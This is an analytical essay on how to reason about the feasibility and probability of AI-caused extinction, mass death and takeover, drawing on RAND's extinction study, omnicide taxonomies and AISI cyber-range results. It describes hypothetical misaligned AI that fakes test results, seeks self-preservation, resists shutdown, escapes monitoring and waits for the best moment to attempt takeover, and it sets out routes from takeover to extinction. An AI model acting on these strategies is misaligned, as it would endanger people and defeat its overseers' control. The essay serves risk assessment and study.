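# Feasibility arguments and worst-case reasoning about catastrophic AI outcomes

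## What possible, feasible and probable mean

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about a catastrophe often begin with what a powerful system could do and end with what it will do, or with what governments and companies should do about it. Three of them turn up again and again. The *argument from difficulty* is that killing every human being would be so hard that it is unlikely to happen. The *argument from a harmless path* is that a powerful system could reach its goals without hurting anyone, and so would leave people alone. The *mere-possibility argument* is that nobody can rule a catastrophe out, and so everybody must plan for one. (People also run it in the other direction, against a safety measure that might conceivably backfire.)

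Each of these steps from one kind of claim to another, and a burglar and a locked house are enough to show where.

The owner of the house has fitted a good lock, but she can't conclude from this that nobody will burgle her, because her risk also depends on how many burglars try the door, which she doesn't know. Suppose there is an even chance of an attempt in any year, and one attempt in ten gets past a lock like hers. Her chance of being burgled is then 5% a year. Her cousin in the country has a flimsy lock that nine burglars in ten could open, but a burglar tries it only one year in a hundred, so the cousin's chance is 0.9%. The owner is more than five times as likely to be burgled as her cousin, even though her house is much harder to break into.

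Once the burglar is inside, he could take the silver from the dining room and leave without waking the family. That doesn't settle whether he will, which depends on whether he knows they are upstairs, whether he came only for the silver, and whether moving quietly would take longer than he'd like.

The owner also cannot prove that no burglar will ever come in through the roof, the cellar or the chimney. If the mere possibility of a break-in were reason enough to act, she would have to fortify the whole building and would have no money left for a smoke alarm.

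### From possible to probable

An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it also breaks no law of nature. These are weak requirements. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) give squaring the circle and levitating to the moon as examples that fail them. They also describe a person with no medical training successfully performing a delicate brain operation, which meets both requirements but which nobody would call feasible.

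Political philosophers took up the word "feasible" to work out when "people will never do that" is a good objection to a proposal for a more just society. To do this, they had to separate what people cannot do from what they will not do. Brennan and Southwood imagine a father so lazy that on Saturday morning he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. His going is improbable but feasible, because he would get there if he tried. They therefore propose that feasibility is a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defines ability in nearly the same way, as being able to do something if one would tend to succeed were one to try and not give up. His example of something possible that nobody is able to do is drawing the jack of hearts from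 a shuffled pack, which happens about once in 52 draws however hard one tries.

Feasibility on this account has a threshold, but a sliding scale is more useful for judging AI risk. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) offers both, as a categorical test and a comparative one. As *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates them, hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as institutions, economic circumstances and other people's motives, only make success less likely, and an agent may overcome them. Soft constraints do not include the agent's own motives, so feasibility in the graded sense is the chance that an attempt at an outcome would succeed if somebody made it.

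Feasibility is also relative to a particular agent at a particular time. In Silva's example, a person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently now, but may well do so later if she studies. The same is true of machines. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. That judgement applies to the systems of its time, and extending it to their successors would require fresh evidence.

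Probability is the chance that the outcome happens at all, by whatever route. Either somebody attempts it and succeeds, or it comes about without an attempt:

P(outcome) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(outcome, given no attempt)

Feasibility affects only one part of this sum, the chance that an attempt would succeed. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, studied whether AI could exterminate humanity. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked whether an attempt could succeed, not whether a system would make one. The second half of the sum, the chance of a catastrophe without any attempt, is easy to forget because a burglary cannot happen that way. Some AI catastrophes might, however. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, mentions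 gradual economic disempowerment as one way AI might destroy humanity, and no system would need to aim at that result.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define feasibility. On the conditional definition, an act is feasible if the agent would succeed if he tried. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood imagines that the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot even try to save a drowning swimmer, although he would easily succeed if he tried. The conditional definition makes the rescue feasible, which strikes many people as wrong. An AI system that would succeed at a mass killing if it tried, but whose training has left it unable to try, would be in the same position. An assessor can count that inability under either feasibility or the chance of an attempt, but counting it under both would count one safeguard twice and make the catastrophe seem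 less likely than it is.

Southwood also describes a family of accounts on which "feasible" means achievable without undue cost. People often use the word this way, which creates ambiguity in this debate. Someone who says that exterminating humanity "isn't feasible" for an AI system may mean that the system would fail, or that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile for it. Evidence about pathogens and bunkers bears on whether the system would fail, but whether the attempt would be worthwhile depends on the system's goals.

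### Which catastrophe

People who argue about "doom" often mean different events. Axios points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scholarly terms are only slightly more precise. *Extinction of the human species* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "existential risk", which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. According to the same review, "global catastrophic risk" has no precise definition.

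Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of control. The following scale adds mass death and uses "takeover" only for a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies. |
| Near-extinction | Human numbers fall drastically, over thousands of years. |
| Mass death | Millions or billions of people die, and the survivors may recover. |
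| Loss of autonomy | AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. |
| Takeover | AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back, though they may leave private life much as it was. |

The rows do not form a single scale of severity, since a takeover might kill nobody, while a terrorist group with an obedient AI system might kill a billion people without any takeover. The probability an author arrives at also depends on which outcomes the author counts. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but not mere loss of control, and they note that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability.

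*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives much lower probabilities for human extinction through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, than for AGI control over the resources that humans now hold. Freitas Groff derived starting probabilities for both outcomes from rough precedents, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he read and combined the precedents, his averages ran from about 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070 and from about 16% to 26% for control. The precedents are loose, and the absolute figures deserve little weight. The comparison is more useful because one analyst made both sets of estimates with one method, and his lowest average for control is still four times his highest for extinction.

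The argument from difficulty is therefore much stronger against extinction than against mass death or takeover. Suppose that an attempt at extinction kills 99% of a population of eight billion. Those who called extinction too hard would be right, but about 7.9 billion people would be dead. Takeover may need far less killing than that. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, after which the country surrendered. The example is good evidence that an attacker can win control without killing most of the population. It is weaker as a model of takeover, because foreign armies helped the Dutch regain their country five years later, and there would be no foreign armies after a worldwide takeover.

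Showing that a system *could* spare everyone's life does little to rule out a takeover. A system that seeks control but does not aim to kill may well treat a bloodless takeover as the harmless option. Conversely, a convincing argument that people would notice a machine's bid for power and switch it off in time would not rule out an attack by terrorists using an obedient system.

How many people would die after a takeover is a separate dispute. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative, predicts that large fractions of humanity would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because Levin thinks humans would fight back. Neither forecast is based on data, but their disagreement shows that the word "takeover" does not imply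 a particular death toll.

### Why a system might try

The chance of an attempt depends on the system's goals. An AI system is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. Misalignment doesn't require malice. For example, a program that learns to fake its test results because its makers reward good results is misaligned in a small way. Cappelen and colleagues give two reasons to expect conflict between people and very powerful systems: resources are scarce, and people plan to keep such systems under control.

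The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to work out for itself that killing is wrong and act accordingly. The thesis is only about what is possible, so someone can accept it and still think that the systems companies actually train will have decent goals.

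*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes could both use more computers, and neither could make much progress after being switched off. This claim goes further than orthogonality because it concerns what a system would have reason to do given its goals. Researchers have proved versions of it under particular assumptions. It does not establish how strong these incentives are, or whether a given system would act on them when lawful and friendly means were also available.

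Writers sometimes combine the two theses and conclude that takeover follows. That conclusion also requires an empirical premise about which goals training produces and how far a system will go to achieve them.

### When nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated *risk*, where people can work out the odds by calculation or from records, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. An insurer who covers burglary deals in risk because she has decades of claims, sorted by street and type of lock. Nobody has such records for a machine more capable than any yet built, and the chance that it would attempt a takeover is uncertain in Knight's sense.

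Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes define *deep uncertainty* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of long-term policy. They use the term for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which models describe how things work, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

The debate about AI has all of these problems. Axios lists estimates of the probability of "doom" of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who added that anyone who produces such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some of the spread must come from different interpretations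 of "doom", so it would shrink if they all answered the same question, but it is unlikely to disappear.

Many statisticians and philosophers would object that anyone who has to act is implicitly betting at some odds, and so may as well write them down. The objection has some merit, but a 15% estimate from insurance claims records is a different basis for a plan than a 15% estimate from intuition. Some decision rules are designed for people who have only an intuitive estimate, or no estimate at all.

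### The order of the questions

The order of the questions matters because the later ones have no definite meaning until the assessor has answered the earlier ones.

1. Which outcome is at issue, by what date, and through which systems or which people using them?
2. If one of them made an attempt, how likely would it be to succeed? People who argue from difficulty tend to stop here.
3. How likely is an attempt, how many might there be, and could the outcome come about without one?
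4. If the system has a harmless way to reach its goal, will it take that way? The answer feeds back into the chance of a harmful attempt, and showing that the way exists is only the beginning of it.
5. What probability, or what range of probabilities, do these answers give when she puts them together?
6. Which worst cases are credible enough to deserve a place in the plan? A mere-possibility argument admits every case that anyone can describe.
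7. Given all this, and given what each option costs and what it would give up, what should people do?

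## Estimating how hard a catastrophe would be

After defining the outcome, an assessor needs some idea of how anyone would bring it about to estimate how likely an attempt would be to succeed. People who warn of extinction often struggle to describe how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, dismisses the arguments as "sci-fi".

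Researchers have left much the same gap. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people who discuss a sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models. The paper's illustration, borrowed from a fictional scenario, has three stages: a superintelligent system exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. It omits the steps between these stages, which are what would make the catastrophe hard to bring about.

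In a scenario study, analysts try to fill in those missing steps. They specify the outcome, list the means by which an actor might bring it about, and look for physical limits on each, such as the number of warheads in the world or the number of people living out of reach. They then work out what the actor would need to carry out the plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the typical course of a catastrophe as a chain: a process involving AI has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation breaks down, and the survivors fail to hold on or recover. Each link needs its own evidence. For example, an AI system's high scores on biology exams are not evidence about whether people on remote islands would survive an epidemic. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one link reduces the risk from that chain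 only, so analysts must still check the alternatives.

### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND, May 2025) follows this method closely. The three researchers began as sceptics. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One good scenario would refute this, so they looked for one. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they set aside whether an AI system would attempt it. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means, since all three are commonly regarded as existential threats.

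The team considered three ways an AI system could get nuclear weapons launched, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, a system could deceive the people who have launch authority, or it could take control of the weapons itself. The Los Angeles Times reports the team's view that safeguards in the command systems prevent an AI-caused launch "at present", but that this could change if governments built AI into the decision chain or a system gained unauthorised access.

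The other obstacle is that launching every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer argues that people are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

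The physical limit deserves more trust than the safeguards. A more capable system might get past the safeguards, but greater intelligence would not add warheads to the existing stockpile. The limit therefore holds for a planner of any ability, as long as the planner has only those weapons and the estimates of their effects are right.

Other experts are less confident that enough people would survive. According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, listed both the malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine among the threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission argues the famine would affect every region, including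 those far from the fighting, and that an editorial in the journal calls the likelihood of both dangers low. But a famine that affects every region would not necessarily kill everyone, and Vermeer's team denies that it would.

Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The margin is narrower than it looks, because if deaths fell evenly, a city of a million would have only about a hundred survivors, who would have to find one another. However, deaths would not fall evenly, and some remote communities might escape altogether. The team thought a combination of pathogens probably could come close to complete lethality. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would then have to reach them or kill them in some other way. The team could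 not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

The team concluded that ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. However, some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and an actor who deliberately produced and released enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the team calls this malicious geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in it.

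The sceptics thought one means would fail, couldn't decide about another, and thought a third would work in theory. Their hypothesis holds only if "conclusively" is read very strictly, or if geoengineering doesn't count as a threat from AI.

### What an attempt would need

The team also worked out what an AI system would need in order to exterminate humanity, and arrived at four requirements:

- the objective of causing human extinction
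- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the system lacked any one of these. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

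This list may well stay useful longer than the three verdicts, because it depends less on the choice of weapon and because observers can check each new generation of systems against it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another RAND team (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to name in advance the observable events that would make them revise their assumptions, such as an AI system completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. For the requirement of surviving without people, a suitable event might be a data centre and its power supply running for months with no human staff.

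The list includes the system's objective, which affects whether the system makes an attempt but not whether the attempt would succeed. An assessor should therefore count it only when estimating the chance of an attempt.

The requirements also describe a system acting alone, but people could supply some of them. A terrorist group that wants to kill everyone already has the objective and can do physical work. In the team's bioweapon scenario, humans rather than an autonomous system oversee and carry out the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some methods may not need all four requirements. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for the geoengineering scenario, and they do not include the ability to operate without maintainers.

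### Whose intention it would be

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort possible cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all human beings, into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They wrote the paper because so many people ask "But how?" when warned of extinction, and they tell one story for each category.

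| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and then the electorate. Solar panels and machine infrastructure replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. |
| A state | Countries give their drone fleets rigid rules for retaliation. Each response triggers another, until a global war kills almost everyone. |
| An institution | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases pathogens and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
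| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in simulated worlds, with AI systems to help. |
| An AI system | Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of human allies. They use the survivors as raw material once their economy can run without people. |

The categories are exhaustive because they cover both unintended killing and killing intended by any possible actor. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits. An attack aimed at only part of the population counts as intentional if it kills nearly everyone. Critch and Tsimerman compare this with homicide law, where intent to murder one person carries over to bystanders.

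Although the categories are exhaustive, each contains only one story out of an unlimited number, and Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how feasible any of the stories is. In the story about individuals, they admit that such a plan would normally have many points of failure, but the plotters solve all the problems by practising in a simulation. This assumes the plan is feasible, which is what a feasibility study is supposed to investigate. The simulation would have to be accurate about events that nobody has observed.

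The taxonomy helps show that RAND's work doesn't rule out AI causing extinction without anyone intending it. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but his claim covers only three means: nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, nobody sets out to exterminate humanity, and people starve because growing food has become less profitable than serving machines. It is reasonable to doubt that governments would let this happen, but RAND's analysis of the three means doesn't settle whether they would.

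The two teams also use different thresholds. Critch and Tsimerman would count a pandemic with 800,000 survivors as an omnicide, while Vermeer and his colleagues would count it as a failed attempt. Critch and Tsimerman's scope is narrower in another respect, because they exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which need not involve killing anyone.

### What a failed search shows

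Suppose that the owner of the house with the good lock pays a locksmith to try to break in. If he gets in through the cellar window, she knows that a burglar could too. If he tries every door and window and fails, she has learned less, because he may have missed something, and a burglar may have better tools. Scenario studies have the same asymmetry. One sound scenario proves that a catastrophe is possible, but failing to find one does not prove that it is impossible. ("Sound" is a strong condition, since a single impossible step spoils the whole scenario.)

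A failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on how good the search was. Imagine an assessor who begins by thinking it 50% likely that a workable route exists. If the analysts would have had an 80% chance of finding such a route, their failure should reduce her estimate to about 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If they would have had only a 10% chance of finding it, the same calculation gives about 47%, so she has hardly any reason to change her mind.

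The analysts' chances of finding a route depended largely on which means they considered. In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its members, so it may have missed methods they could not foresee.

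RAND's defenders can answer that nobody can assess a method that nobody has named. However clever a system is, it is limited to the materials, energy and machinery available to it, and a critic who thinks three methods are too few should suggest a fourth. Otherwise no study could ever count as evidence against extinction, because there would always be some unnamed method it hadn't assessed.

This is a good answer as far as the analysts' work goes, but a system could still use means they haven't named. That possibility matters less if the system is only somewhat better than human experts, because those experts already know roughly what tools it would have. If it is far more capable, their list could be badly incomplete, and an assessor should reserve some probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

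An analyst can also look for obstacles that almost any method would face. An attacker would have to reach people who live far apart, many of whom would hide once they realised what was happening. If the method needed follow-up, the attacker would also have to keep its own machinery running in the meantime. Identifying such obstacles is more useful than adding another weapon to the list, because they make even unlisted methods harder.

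Requiring total extinction makes it easier to conclude that a plan would fail, because the plan must not miss a single community large enough to carry on. The conclusion also depends on how long a period the analyst considers. Vermeer's team points out that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so an attack that people survived could still lead to their extinction later, as could a takeover.

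### How a poor study shows itself

A reader doesn't need to be an expert on epidemics or nuclear winter to notice when a feasibility study doesn't state what level of AI capability it assumes. "AI couldn't do this" may be true of a chatbot but false of a system that runs factories. RAND's conclusions don't all refer to the same kind of system. Its nuclear conclusion depends partly on constraints that exist today, whereas its pathogen scenario allows for a future with generally capable robots. Axios says that today's AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause a doomsday, but it also reports that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

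Another fault is that the published verdicts assess each means of attack separately, although an attacker's best plan could combine them and be easier than any of the three alone. Suppose that each of two attacks would, on its own, leave 1% of eight billion people alive. If the same people would survive both, because they live in the same remote places, 80 million are left after the two attacks. If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the other, only 800,000 are left. Vermeer's team acknowledges that a capable adversary would realistically use several methods, and that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if another weapon killed the survivors.

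The conclusion should also go no further than the list of means examined. A careful study can support "We found no way to do it by these means, for a system with these abilities", but not "AI cannot kill everyone". Sometimes the analysts are careful and later accounts exaggerate their findings. Vermeer wrote that each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports his conclusion as extinction being "highly unlikely", which is a claim about probability, but his team had not estimated the chance of an attempt. ConsumerAffairs also describes climate change as an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics as a bigger threat, although malicious geoengineering was the only means the team called a true extinction threat.

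## From difficulty to probability

Suppose that analysts have shown convincingly that an attempt to kill everyone would almost certainly fail. To judge how reassuring this is, an assessor can start with the part of the probability formula that deals with attempts:

P(catastrophe by attempt) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The argument from difficulty is right that difficulty limits the probability of catastrophe. Neither factor can be greater than 1, so the product cannot exceed the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability that a single attempt causes a catastrophe is at most one in a thousand, even if somebody is certain to try. An assessor can rely on this limit without knowing what any AI system or terrorist wants, which is useful because goals are much harder to study than pathogens and bunkers. Difficulty can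 also lower the first factor, the chance that somebody tries, since an attacker who expects to fail may not bother.

However, the ceiling applies only to a single attempt by an attacker of a given ability to cause the outcome the analysts studied. It also depends on their figure being right.

### When an attempt is worth making

Let B be what an attacker would gain by succeeding and C what it would lose by failing, both compared with not trying and both on the attacker's own scale of values. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from an attempt is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive only if

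p > C / (B + C)

An attacker that would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding needs a better than even chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If it would lose nine times as much as it would gain, it needs a chance above 90%. Terrorists who are willing to die have little to lose, and if their loss from failure (C) is 1/99 of their gain from success (B), any chance above 1% is enough. An AI system might be in a similar position if it expected its makers to shut it down whatever it did.

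The threshold also identifies what deterrence can change. People can lower p with better defences, or raise C by making failure worse for whoever tries. They can also make not trying more attractive, which both lowers B and raises C.

So far this favours the argument from difficulty, because a high threshold means fewer attempts. But an attacker that calculates will act when it is likely to succeed, so average difficulty is a poor guide to its chance of success. A burglar who watches the street can wait until the family is on holiday, when the house is easier to rob than on an average night.

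A misaligned system might, for example, be in any of a hundred equally likely situations. In 90 of them, people are watching it closely and an attempt would have a 1% chance of success. In the other ten, it has escaped their control and the chance is 95%. The average chance of success across all hundred situations is 10.4%. If the system makes an attempt only when its chance of success is at least 90%, it will try in only ten situations, so P(attempt) is 10%. The probability that it tries and succeeds is 9.5%, which is 10% multiplied by the 95% chance of success in those ten situations. Multiplying P(attempt) by the average chance instead gives about 1%, which is too low because the average includes situations in which the system would not try.

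The formula requires the chance of success *given an attempt*. It is easy to use the chance of success in a typical situation by mistake, since a feasibility study normally describes typical conditions. The error is worse when the system is patient. A system that expects its chances to improve can do better by waiting, so a period without an attempt is weak evidence that it will never try.

All this assumes an attacker that weighs gains against losses and judges its own chances accurately, and plenty of human criminals do neither. An overconfident system would make more attempts and fail at more of them, which would make the average difficulty a better guide. Nobody knows how consistently a future system would make these calculations, but the more capable it is, the riskier it is to assume that it will time its attempts badly.

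### How quickly difficulty changes

Even a correct estimate of difficulty can go out of date. The clearest measurements of this come from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a series of "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range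 in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

Neither result measures how well the model would do against a well-defended target. The ranges had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

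On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

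The article also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network to respond to an intrusion, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The range was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports, and the models might do better with more money or a human guide.

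Laboratory work has so far yielded much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

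This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but not against a useful one.

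The trial was also artificial in ways that bias its result in opposite directions. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so real novices would face obstacles that the participants didn't. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models dated from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do.

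The two sets of results don't directly compare hacking with biology. AISI tested models acting alone, whereas in the laboratory trial people did the work and AI only advised. The latest models AISI tested were also more than a year newer than most of those in the trial. Still, some of the gap is clearly due to how quickly mistakes can be corrected. A model can try a command, read the error message and try again within seconds, while a novice whose cells are dying has to start again and wait for days. (Both groups in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.) A plan that requires both hacking and laboratory work can't be more likely to succeed than the harder of the two, however good the hacking becomes.

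The experts misjudged the difficulty in both directions. AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did, while the specialists and forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues expected 12% of the novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Estimates of difficulty should therefore be dated and include a wide margin of error. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. The estimate depends on few long tasks, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction. But if a field is moving anywhere near that fast, a year-old judgement that AI can't do something deserves little weight.

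### One attempt or fifty

An attacker who fails may try again, and others may try too. If each of 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 independent attempts at a 0.1% chance each, it is about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world has some weakness that gives every attempt a 10% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it has no such weakness and every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is now just under 10%, because trying again is useless if the weakness doesn't exist. In the extreme case, where the attempts either all succeed or all fail, 50 are no more dangerous than one. Copies of a single AI model may come close to this, since they are likely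 to produce the same plan and make the same mistakes.

After a failed attempt, the attacker learns what went wrong, but so do the defenders, who may switch the attacker off or tighten security everywhere. An assessor should therefore count only the attempts that would still happen after earlier ones had failed. There could be many small attacks that people might not notice, but an AI system that openly tried to seize power might get only one or two attempts before governments reacted.

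The number of attempts also depends on how many people have the means. Some companies publish "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and modify. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a narrower gap, although it doesn't claim that open-weight models will match the most recent advances. Thousands of people may have access next year to a capability that one company guards this year. With that many potential attackers, the average person's caution offers little protection, because those with the least to lose will have the lowest thresholds for trying.

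### Ways round the difficulty

RAND's analysts studied how hard it would be to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an attacker could take control first and then, once nobody was able to resist, bring about extinction by any means and over any period. Remote communities, which would keep a pathogen from killing everyone, are a serious obstacle to an attacker in a hurry, but they are much less of one if the attacker already rules and has centuries to find them.

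To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a direct attempt at extinction has a 0.1% chance of success, while an attempt at takeover has a 5% chance and one in five successful takeovers ends in extinction. A takeover attempt then has a 1% chance of ending in extinction, ten times the chance for a direct attempt. An accurate study of direct attempts alone could therefore miss most of the extinction risk.

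These figures assume that takeover is much easier, and that assumption needs its own evidence. In the Observatory's example, Rotterdam in 1940, the number of deaths understates the effort that conquest took. The raid came on the fifth day of a German invasion, and the threat to bomb more cities worked because there was an army in the country to exploit it. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army, whether robots or human followers, to take over a country with a small massacre.

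Other routes to catastrophe involve no attempt to cause one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as an attack by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions. Familiar problems such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability wear down society's ability to recover, until some shock sets off a collapse that it can't reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

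Deterrence is irrelevant here because nobody is choosing whether to cause the collapse. This route belongs in the part of the full formula for outcomes that occur without an attempt.

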